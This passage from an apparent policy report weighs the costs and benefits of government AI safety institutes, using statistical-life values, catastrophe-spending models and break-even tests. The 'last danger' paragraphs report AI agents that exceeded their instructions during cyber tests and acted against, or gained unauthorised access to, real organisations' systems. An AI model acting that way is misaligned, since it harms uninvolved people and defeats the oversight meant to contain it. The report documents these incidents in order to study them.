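In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. ABC News's November account of informal reporting to the White House relied on two former officials. The move could bring the people who understand the tests closer to those who make decisions. It could also take three senior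 staff out of a very small body and leave the rest with less protection from political pressure.

The British record comes mostly from documents, while much of the American one comes from people who would not give their names.

| Evidence | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Zero Energy results and their caveats | UK AISI |
| Weaknesses credited to UK AISI | The developers' own system cards |
| Assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 | NIST |
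| Classified testing given to other agencies | The executive order itself |
| Halt to the center's public reports | Unnamed sources, though members of both parties have written to the administration about it |
| The center's small part in decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 | Transformer's reporting, partly from unnamed sources |
| Closer control by the White House | Unnamed current and former officials, in two separate reports |
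| Request to withhold models from UK AISI | Unnamed sources and an unnamed senior official |

There is more evidence for the halt than its row shows. A White House spokeswoman who responded to the Journal did not deny the report, and described the president's AI policy as the work of many agencies.

### Whether the response works, and whether it was needed

A response can fail even when everyone cooperates. A developer may block the exact wording testers used but not a slight variation of it. Following the NCSC's advice takes money and staff time, since a company can't patch within hours unless someone is on duty to do it. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British business networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. Many organisations have evidently not followed older versions of the same advice.

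In late November a cyber attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions kept benefit claimants out of many online services for days. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it. Attacks that the warnings prevented would not have made the news, so this one doesn't prove that the warnings were useless.

It is even harder to judge how much an institute adds to what others already do. Developers have their own testers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. The institute probably adds least when it looks for ordinary ways round a chatbot's safeguards, because many others do too. It probably adds most when a test needs secret knowledge, or when the result has to reach ministers or the NCSC quickly. Even then, Haigh's advice was not new, so the Zero Energy test mainly added urgency.

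The September gap could provide a rough test of what UK AISI contributes. The institute could compare the weaknesses it finds in Claude Opus 5.5 and the other models it missed with those it finds in models it examined before release. If the missed models had more serious weaknesses at launch, part of the difference would reflect the institute's work. American agencies had asked to review the missed models first, so the comparison would show only what a British test adds to an American one. A handful of models is too few for a firm result.

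The benefits of joint work can be counted twice. If the Kimi K3 assessment prevented an attack, the British and American institutes could not both claim the whole benefit.

### How an institute could add to the danger

People with insurance sometimes take less care because someone else will pay for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. An institute does not create moral hazard in this way, because it pays no compensation and leaves a developer whose model causes harm with whatever liability it already had. But companies or ministers may think a model safer than it is because a government body has tested it, and so take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

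If testing cuts the risk from each release by a share *r*, total risk still rises when the number of risky releases grows by more than 1/(1 − *r*) − 1. For example, an institute that made each release 20% less risky would not reduce total risk if its approval led companies to increase the number of risky releases by 25%.

UK AISI can reply that it cannot grant licences and that its public statements are far from reassuring. Its directors told the Prime Minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". This reply is less convincing for the US center, because people who know that it tests American models but cannot publish its findings may take its silence for approval.

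A second danger is political capture, in which an institute could soften its findings to suit the government of the day or the companies it tests. The American changes have raised fears of government capture, though they might also give the center more influence. In Britain, pressure is more likely to come from industry, because UK AISI needs the companies' goodwill, recruits from them and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

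Such ties have also drawn criticism at a different public body, ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

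The institute's defenders can argue that the people who know how to test frontier models are those who have built them. They can also point out that UK AISI published the Zero Energy results and named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when its own tests went wrong. Publication is a good protection against capture, and the US center has lost much of that protection.

An institute might also help developers make their models more capable. Engineers can use a hard test to find a model's weaknesses, and they could train models on a realistic simulated network. Alignment research can make a model more useful as well as safer, which gives its developer a reason to sell it more widely. The main reply is that developers spend so much on their own tests and experiments that an institute's contribution to capability must be small. An institute can also keep its hardest tests private. The US center differs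 because its mandate includes helping industry to "harness" commercial AI and securing American dominance of international standards.

Government access could also attract spies. The Next Web reported that several federal officials had publicly questioned giving the government unreleased models because hostile states might try to steal them. Testers can reduce this risk by using a model on the developer's computers instead of holding a copy, though this may limit what they can examine.

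The last danger is an accident during testing. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, had gone well beyond their instructions during a cyber test and taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), staff had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and the agents misused it in a small number of runs.

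The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. With help from the NCSC, it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, nearly two months later.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that the agents' actions had failed, that staff had caught and stopped them quickly, and that the institute existed to find such behaviour. The discovery was important, but people who never agreed to take part in the test bore some of the risk, and UK AISI could have made the same discovery with tighter controls.

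Developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cyber test runs and found three in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000. Companies would run such tests whether or not institutes existed, so an institute is responsible only for the runs it adds. A fair estimate of its value must still subtract the expected harm from those runs, which grows as models become more capable.

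### What money can fix and what needs authority

Discovery would benefit most from more money. UK AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and a harder replacement will take engineers, computers and outside specialists. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) similarly argues that the US center has the right focus but lacks capacity.

An institute's access to models depends on authority. Even if Britain passed a law compelling developers to share models, it might struggle to enforce that law against an American company that had instructions from its own government. Better pay could help an institute keep staff whom companies trust, but more money would not have ended the September dispute.

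A lack of authority also limits what institutes can do, most severely in the US. Transformer points out that even a budget as large as UK AISI's might not give the center the power to do its job, because nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The proposed AI Security Act would give that kind of power to the NSA instead, by assigning it the reviews. Under the discussion draft that would authorize $100 million a year, the center would license independent auditors and frontier developers would have to hire one, but the developers could still ignore the auditors' recommendations.

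The effect of a warning depends largely on whether hospitals, companies and ministries pay for their own repairs. An institute has more control over whether its work adds to what others would do anyway, because it can choose work that nobody else is able or willing to do.

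## Putting a value on the losses

An institute's benefit depends on the size of the harm, *L*, as well as on whether its tests help prevent it. The harms that institutes worry about vary widely in size. A cyber attack can stop a carmaker's factories for a month, a pandemic can kill millions, and some researchers think advanced AI could kill nearly everyone. Accountants can estimate the cost of the cyber attack from lost sales and repair bills. The losses from the other two are largely deaths, so their value depends on how much a government will pay to prevent a death.

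### A severe cyber incident

In September 2025 a cyber attack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that grades such attacks, estimated that it cost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Most of the cost was lost output at the company and its suppliers. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate.

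Insurers also model attacks that have never happened. In 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated that an attack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is an average across three versions of the event, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, so it is much less certain than the Jaguar Land Rover estimate. For a severe incident of a kind that has already happened, £2 billion to £8 billion is a reasonable range.

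Lost sales are not always a loss to the country. A customer who buys a car in January instead of October has only postponed the purchase. British appraisal rules count effects on UK residents, so they leave out the part of Jaguar Land Rover's lost profit that fell on its Indian owner, Tata Motors. Ransoms, however, can count as a loss. Economists normally ignore transfers of money, because one person's loss is another's gain, but *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for judging public spending, recommends treating the proceeds of crime as money that has left British society. An attack can also do harm that hardly affects output, such as leaving people on benefits unable to reach a service for days.

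*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports Gordon and Loeb's 2002 finding that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best budget for protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. A company with a 10% yearly chance of a £1.9 billion loss has an expected loss of £190 million, so its best budget would be at most about £70 million a year. The limit exists because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. It covers all protective spending, so an institute's budget and the companies' own security spending would have to fit within it together.

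### The price of a small risk of death

Governments price deaths by looking at what people pay for small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That total is called the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current official figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen with prices and incomes.

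Britain calls the same idea the value of a prevented fatality. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* puts the average cost of a road death in Great Britain at £2,411,659 (about $3.2 million), which is in 2023 prices despite the title. British officials are supposed to take the current value from the UK government's *TAG data book*, which the Department for Transport updated in November 2026, so the £2.4 million figure may not be the latest. For a fatal collision, about two thirds of the casualty cost is pain, grief and suffering, one third is lost output, and less than 1% is medical care.

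The American value for preventing a death is more than four times the British one. Americans are richer, but the methods also differ. US agencies rely mainly on the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* notes that Britain's survey-based method has not changed since 1997. An institute that prevented the same number of deaths in each country would therefore be valued more than four times as highly in the United States as in Britain.

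Multiplying these values by a population gives a monetary value for the largest losses. The table includes the death of five in every nine people because Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population below 9 billion.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 69 million | 340 million |
| Value per life | £2.41m | $14.2m |
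| Death of five in nine | £92 trillion | $2,700 trillion |
| Death of everyone | £166 trillion | $4,800 trillion |
| Death of everyone, in years of GDP | about 55 | about 150 |

The £166 trillion total makes sense only when multiplied by a small change in probability, because no one could pay that much to stay alive. On these figures, cutting the chance of everyone's death by one in a million is worth £166 million to Britain, or £2.41 a person. People regularly make choices about small sums and small risks.

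Multiplying a risk by the value of a statistical life (VSL) becomes less accurate as the change in risk gets larger. By this method, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $142,000 to each American, more than most earn in a year. People cannot pay in proportion to the risk when the bill takes most of their income, so the method overstates what they would pay to remove a large risk, though it probably understates the compensation they would demand for accepting one. The UK government's manual says that its figure prices small changes in risk, is "not the value of a life" and is not meant for emergencies or rescues. Under that guidance, the figure could be used to plan next year's research budget, but not to decide whether to shut down a dangerous system during a live incident.

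The VSL is also estimated from risks that kill one person and leave everyone else alive, so the £166 trillion includes only the sum of the individual deaths. Many people think the death of everyone would be worse than that sum, because it would end everything earlier generations built and prevent everything later ones might do.

### A pandemic

David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in October 2020 that Covid would cost the United States $16 trillion, close to a year's GDP. Just under half was lost output. The rest was early deaths, lasting damage to survivors' health, and mental illness. They valued each death at $7 million and used a projection of 625,000 deaths, which gives about $4.4 trillion. Shulman and Thornley point out that confirmed deaths later passed 1.2 million, which adds about $4 trillion and brings the total to $20 trillion. At the current official value of a statistical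 life, the deaths alone come to $17 trillion.

The same method gives a rough estimate for Britain. About 230,000 people had Covid on their death certificates, which at £2.41 million per death comes to £555 billion. British GDP fell by about a tenth in 2020, a loss of roughly £220 billion. The total is about £775 billion, leaving out lost output in later years, lasting illness and lost schooling.

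Both calculations give every death the same value. Covid mostly killed old people, who on average had fewer years left than the road users on whom the official values are based, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths would give a lower total. An engineered pandemic might kill more young adults, which would raise the total again.

Pandemics have happened often enough for a rough estimate of their frequency. Shulman and Thornley assume one on the scale of Covid per century, or a 1% chance each year, which makes the expected American loss $160 billion a year using the original $16 trillion estimate. Reducing the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. They think the measures they recommend could easily achieve that for less money, and this part of their argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. An AI institute could claim credit only for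 reducing the risk of pandemics that someone starts with a model's help, and there is no historical frequency for those.

### How much a country would pay to avoid extinction

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), also starts with Covid. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP, largely because people limited their economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade at least that high, so Jones suggests that comparable spending to reduce that risk could be worthwhile.

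He accepts that the comparison has limits. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% figure also covers only the people who died despite the precautions, while the benefit of the precautions was the deaths they prevented. The comparison is better evidence of what a frightened country will accept than of what it gains by doing so.

His second step uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger lies ten to twenty years away, spreading that sum over the period would mean paying 5–10% of income each year. That price assumes the spending removes the whole risk, so he then asks how much of the risk money can remove.

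In his model, one typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of *T* years. At the end of the period everyone either dies or survives into a normal future. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar gives as much benefit as a dollar of consumption would. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

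Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses cautious values for all three: 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 for the value of life, since $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplied together, these give 1.8%.

For the full calculation he needs a curve that links spending to risk. In slightly simplified notation it is

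risk after spending = *R* × (1 − *f* + *f* × *e*^(−*k* × *s* × *T*)),

where *R* is the risk without any spending, *f* is the share of it that money could ever remove, and *k* measures how well money works. He sets *R* at 1%, *f* at a half and *T* at ten years. To set *k*, he asks what share of the removable risk a country would eliminate by spending its entire GDP for one year, and assumes a half, which makes *k* about 0.69. If the country spends 15.8% of GDP for ten years, the exponential term falls to 0.33 and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. According to the model, 15.8% is the best share. It gives no weight to future generations.

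| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
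| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values for the uncertain quantities. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

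These shares look too high by the paper's own arithmetic. He values removing half of the risk, the most that can be removed, at 0.6 of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, more than two and a half times that value, and removes only a third of the risk. The equations appear to include only one year of the consumption that people give up, although the spending lasts ten.

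If all ten years are counted, spending a full year's GDP would remove half of a danger worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, a return of 30 cents on the dollar. The first dollars spent would return about 42 cents each, which is still a loss, so the best baseline spending would fall to zero. The simpler estimate would fall from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.18%, which is still some $50 billion a year for the United States. In the abstract published with the chapter version in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones still claims that spending at least 1% of GDP can be justified in most of the cases considered.

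People still place a high value on avoiding a 1% risk of death after this correction. Whether a country should spend heavily then depends on *k*, which rests on a guess about what spending 100% of GDP would achieve. No country will test that guess, and it is an especially poor guide to small budgets, since applying it to an institute that costs a few thousandths of 1% of GDP means extrapolating a long way. The curve makes the first $100 million barely more useful than the hundredth $100 million, whereas real programmes usually start with the cheapest and most promising work. If the first dollars were two and a half times as effective as the curve implies, some spending would be worthwhile even in the corrected baseline. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

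Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, used a different method and reached an even larger figure. In their model, a planner who faces a risk of about 1% would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid it. They assume that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, which makes survival extremely valuable. The 10% is for removing the risk entirely, and the calculation leaves out whether any available programme could do that.

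### The case from ordinary cost-benefit rules

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue from the tests that US agencies already apply to roads and pollution, so that a government can use their argument without taking a view on distant generations. Some philosophers argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent vast numbers of future people from existing. Shulman and Thornley think that argument goes too far, since it would require extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept them.

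The calculation starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% a decade. Multiplying that by five ninths gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in such an event in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

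Next they list measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in a few steps:

- A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the low end of the official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
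- If the whole benefit comes ten years later and loses 7% of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

Even on assumptions chosen to be unfavourable, the benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if no one else were counted. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, the main official value of a statistical life for 2021 ($11.8 million) and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

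The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the measures would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit the evidence as well as ours does, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This apparently modest assumption implies more than ten times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones's baseline does. The two papers agree on the value of lives and differ mainly over how much spending can reduce risk.

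The result is also sensitive to the value placed on a year of healthy life. When they use $100,000, a threshold closer to those in medicine, the benefit falls to $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, the older American benchmark, the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth, although they think many of its parts would still be worth funding.

AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion of the package's $319.6 billion in itemised costs. About 94% of the total is for biological threats, including a national system to look for new pathogens in waste water. The package could therefore pass the test even if its AI spending achieved nothing, so passing is not evidence that an AI institute is worth its budget. The paper does show that an institute's supporters need only evidence that the institute reduces the risk, not a special theory about future generations.

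### Paying extra to avoid a gamble

Most people would pay more than 0.5% of what they have to avoid a 1% chance of losing half of it. Economists often measure this dislike of risk with a single number, *g*, called constant relative risk aversion. At *g* = 0 a person doesn't mind risk at all, and values between 1 and 4 are common in applied work. The most that someone would pay to remove a risk, π, as a share of consumption, satisfies

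(1 − π)^(1−*g*) = (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *l*)^(1−*g*),

where *p* is the probability of the loss and *l* is the share of consumption lost. The formula holds for any *g* except 1, which needs a logarithm. With *g* = 2 and a 20% loss, the right-hand side is 0.99 + 0.01 ÷ 0.8 = 1.0025, and so π = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.0025, or 0.249%. The risk premium is the part of π above the expected loss, here 0.049%.

| Share lost, with a 1% chance | Expected loss | Most a person would pay (*g* = 2) |
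|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.249% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.99% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 49.7% |

The premium worth paying above the expected loss is negligible for small losses but large for huge ones. The Jaguar Land Rover attack cost about 0.06% of British GDP, so a country that could spread such a loss evenly should pay almost exactly the expected loss to avoid it. Avoiding a disaster that cost a fifth of consumption would be worth about 25% more than the expected loss, and avoiding one that cost half would be worth nearly double.

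The figures in the table are for removing a risk completely, but an institute only makes some losses less likely. Spending to make a loss less likely is called self-protection. Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt proved in 1985 that someone who dislikes risk more will spend more on self-insurance, like the sprinklers in the house example, but may spend either more or less on self-protection, like the new wiring.

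A person who is indifferent to risk and faces a 1% chance of losing 95% of consumption would pay 0.48% of consumption to halve that chance. The figure rises to 1.3% when risk aversion, *g*, is 1 and 2.1% when *g* is 2, but then falls to 1.4% at 3 and 1.0% at 4. It falls because the disaster leaves only 5% of consumption, so a person who had paid 2.1% would have to live on 2.9%. With a 50% loss, the amount a person would pay keeps rising with *g* over the ordinary range, and someone with *g* = 2 would pay 0.49% to halve the risk, about twice what a risk-neutral person would pay. Appeals to caution therefore support paying extra to reduce the chance of serious disasters, but they become unreliable for the near-total losses that people usually have in mind when they make them.

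### Fat tails

Suppose a disaster that kills 1 million people has a 1% chance each year, and a disaster ten times as deadly is always one fifth as likely. The expected deaths each year are then 10,000 from disasters that kill 1 million, 20,000 from those that kill 10 million, 40,000 from those that kill 100 million, and 80,000 from those that kill a billion. Statisticians call this a fat tail, because the probabilities shrink more slowly than the harm grows. If a disaster ten times as deadly were one twentieth as likely, the expected deaths would be 10,000, 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250, and an analyst could ignore the largest disasters without much error.

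Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist who worked on climate change, showed in 2009 that cost-benefit analysis can fail when the distribution of losses has a fat tail. If people are risk-averse in the way the formula above describes, and the probability of a loss doesn't fall fast enough as losses approach 100%, the amount they should pay to avoid the risk has no upper limit. In the last row of the table, a 1% chance of losing 99% of consumption already justifies giving up half of it.

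An unlimited willingness to pay can't guide a budget, and it would apply equally to asteroids, engineered viruses and anything else that might end civilisation. Weitzman proposed capping the loss with something like a VSL for civilisation as a whole. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special conditions, and that people don't pay unlimited sums to avoid very unlikely disasters. A cap makes the value finite, but the value then depends heavily on the level of the cap and on probabilities that nobody can measure. For AI, this means that most of an institute's calculated value could come from the scenarios with the least evidence behind them. A careful estimate would report the value from cyber attacks and pandemics separately from the value from extinction, so that a sceptic could leave extinction out.

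### Several disasters at once

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argued in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that governments can't judge large dangers one at a time. If preventing any one of five disasters would justify spending 15% of consumption, a country that spent that much on each would have a quarter of its consumption left. Each payment makes the next a greater sacrifice, so the best policy may be to prevent some of the disasters and accept the others, even though preventing each would be worthwhile on its own.

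The interaction can also work in a project's favour. If two separate dangers each had a 50% chance of killing everyone, removing one would raise the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other as well would raise it to 100%. The second project is worth twice as much once the first is in place, so a government that assessed each on its own could wrongly reject both.

When risks are low, removing one danger barely changes the value of removing another. With two dangers of 1% each, removing the first adds 0.99 points to the chance of survival and removing the second adds 1 point. Jones says his model could include other risks through the rate at which people discount the future, and that small ones would change little. The loss of consumption from paying for several programmes matters more if we take his percentages of GDP literally, since advocates of spending on pandemics or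 nuclear war could produce similar figures. An institute's budget is too small to reduce consumption much, so Martin and Pindyck's warning applies mainly to programmes that cost whole percentage points of GDP.

### Whose losses count

The UK government's manual defines the social value of a proposal as its value to UK residents, who are less than 1% of the world's people. On that definition, the benefit of cutting the chance of a disaster that kills most of humanity by 0.1 percentage points is about 38,000 British lives saved on average, worth £92 billion before discounting. The same cut would save 5 million lives worldwide, worth £12 trillion at the British value per life, or 130 times as much.

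A safety measure can be worth buying for the world but not for any one country. The $400 billion package would cost about £300 billion and be worth £92 billion to Britain, so Britain should not buy it alone, even though the world as a whole would gain enormously. If countries shared the cost in proportion to GDP, Britain would pay about £10 billion for the same benefit. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would be too expensive for the United States on their cautious assumptions but worthwhile for a coalition.

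Each country would still prefer the others to pay. When UK AISI finds a weakness in an American model and the developer fixes it, customers everywhere are safer, and most of them pay no British tax. A calculation that counts only national benefits therefore undervalues an institute, and if every government calculates this way, all of them will spend too little.

Governments sometimes count benefits abroad, as the Biden administration did when it included harm to foreigners in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide. Doing the same for deaths requires choosing a value of a statistical life (VSL). Using each country's own VSL would make a life in a rich country worth many times one in a poor country, while using the American figure for everyone would produce totals that poorer countries could never act on.

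Britain could avoid some of these problems. According to the UK government's manual, officials usually can't measure the benefits of defence in money, so they typically compare the costs of different ways to reach a goal that ministers have already set. Ministers now describe UK AISI's work largely as security, and could judge it in the same way. They would then not need to put a price on lives, British or foreign, but they would no longer be assessing whether the goal was worth the money.

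## Calculating whether the budget is worth paying

A budget pays for itself if it lowers the expected loss by at least as much as it costs. Nobody has measured how much an institute lowers any of the losses priced above, but we can easily calculate how much it would have to lower them to justify its budget.

### The break-even sum

The calculation is a single division:

break-even cut in the yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ loss.

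The Institute for Progress estimates that a fully equipped US center would need $84 million a year. Dividing that by a $1 trillion loss gives 0.000084, so the center would cover its cost on average if it lowered the yearly chance of such a loss by 0.0084 percentage points, for example from 0.5% to 0.4916%.

| Loss | Size | Budget | Break-even cut in the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on the scale of NotPetya | $10bn | $84m | 0.84 points, or 1 in 119 |
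| Very large disaster | $1tn | $84m | 0.0084 points, or 1 in 11,900 |
| Pandemic like Covid, US | $16tn | $84m | 0.0005 points, or 1 in 190,000 |
| Death of everyone in the US | $4,800tn | $84m | 1 in 57 million |
| Attack on the scale of Jaguar Land Rover | £1.9bn | £60m | 3.2 points, or 1 in 32 |
| Pandemic like Covid, UK | £775bn | £60m | 0.0077 points, or 1 in 12,900 |
| Death of everyone in the UK | £166tn | £60m | 1 in 2.8 million |

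An institute can't remove more risk than there is. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack were 0.5%, the expected loss would be $50 million a year, so even eliminating that risk would not, on its own, justify spending $84 million. In practice an institute works on several dangers and the savings add up, so each row overstates the risk reduction it needs from any one of them.

At the official values of preventing a death, an annual budget of $84 million breaks even if it prevents about six American deaths a year, and one of £60 million if it prevents about 25 British deaths.

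Governments use break-even analysis when they know the cost of a measure but can't price its benefit. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a post on an environmental law blog, presents it as one way to combine known costs with unpriced benefits. When American car regulators required better rear visibility, the benefits they could price fell short of the cost. Sunstein (2024) recounts that they pointed to harms the standard value of a life might miss, such as the lifelong anguish of parents who run over their own children. A break-even calculation would show how much preventing that anguish had to be worth to justify the rule.

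The method's weakness is that a small required cut in risk looks easy to achieve. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, a cut of 0.0084 percentage points means removing 1.7% of the whole risk, which is hard for a body that can't order anyone to do anything.

### Numbers for the five links

The five links traced earlier (access, discovery, action, effect and addition) give a way to estimate what share of a risk an institute removes. The values here are illustrative, and no one has measured them.

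Suppose the institute gets a dangerous model in time in half of cases (0.5) and finds the problem in 30% of those (0.3). Someone with authority acts on 40% of its findings (0.4), the action removes 30% of the loss (0.3), and half of the time nobody else would have prompted it (0.5). Then

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.009,

so the institute removes 0.9% of the risk. If a $1 trillion loss has a 5% chance of happening in a decade, the expected loss is $50 billion and the institute saves $450 million of it. Ten years at $84 million cost $840 million, so the budget fails, returning 54 cents on the dollar. With a $2 trillion loss the saving is $900 million and the budget barely passes.

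British officials use the term "switching value" for the value at which a decision changes, and the UK government's manual has a section on it. The table gives the switching value of each input with the others held fixed, then the return per dollar at a low and a high guess.

| Input | Starting value | Switching value | Low and high guess | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.2 to 0.9 | $0.21 to $0.96 |
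| Discovery | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.1 to 0.6 | $0.18 to $1.07 |
| Action | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.1 to 0.7 | $0.13 to $0.94 |
| Effect | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.1 to 0.6 | $0.18 to $1.07 |
| Addition | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.1 to 0.8 | $0.11 to $0.86 |
| Chance per decade | 5% | 9.3% | 0.5% to 20% | $0.05 to $2.14 |
| Size of loss | $1tn | $1.87tn | $100bn to $10tn | $0.05 to $5.36 |

The model multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the benefit, but some could plausibly be much further from their starting values than others. Informed people's estimates of the size and chance of the loss differ by a factor of a hundred, so those two inputs affect the answer more than any single link. Even perfect access would bring the benefit to only $1.07 per dollar spent, just above break-even.

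Changing all five links together has a larger effect than changing one. Raising each by about 13% is enough to break even. The institute removes 0.002% of the risk if every link is at its low guess and 18% if every link is at its high guess, a ratio of about 9,000 to one.

Access and action probably rise together, so multiplying their averages gives too low a figure. A developer that hands over its model early is also more likely to fix what the testers find. Suppose half of developers are cooperative, with access at 0.8 and action at 0.7, and the other half are not, with access at 0.2 and action at 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, whose product is 0.2. But averaging the two groups' products gives 0.29, which raises the saving from $450 million to about $650 million, still too little but closer.

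Changing the cost has less effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a larger center would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The first decade would therefore cost between $825 million and $1.8 billion. The low end averages $82.5 million a year, almost the same as $84 million.

### What a test result is worth

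A test has value only if some result would change what somebody does. If a government will allow a release no matter what the testers report, it gains nothing from even an accurate report.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Releasing it with the flaw would do $2 billion of harm on average. Holding it back for repairs would remove any flaw but cost $300 million in delayed benefits, whether or not there was one. Without a test, releasing has an expected cost of $200 million (10% of $2 billion), which is less than $300 million, so releasing is better.

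Now add a test that catches 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models.

| Result | How often | Chance of a flaw | Expected harm if released | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 17% | 47% | $941m | Hold back |
| Clean | 83% | 2.4% | $48m | Release |

More than half the alarms are false because sound models outnumber flawed ones nine to one, but acting on them still lowers the expected cost from $200 million to $91 million. That $91 million consists of $51 million for delays and $40 million for flaws the test misses. The test is therefore worth $109 million.

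That value is fragile:

| Change | Value of the test |
|---|---|
| None | $109m |
| False alarms on 30% of sound models | $55m |
| False alarms on 50% | About $1m |
| Holding back costs $1bn | Nothing, since releasing is better even after an alarm |
| Chance of a flaw is 1% | Nothing, since an alarm is nearly always false |
| Chance of a flaw is 50% | Nothing, since a clean result isn't reassuring enough to release |

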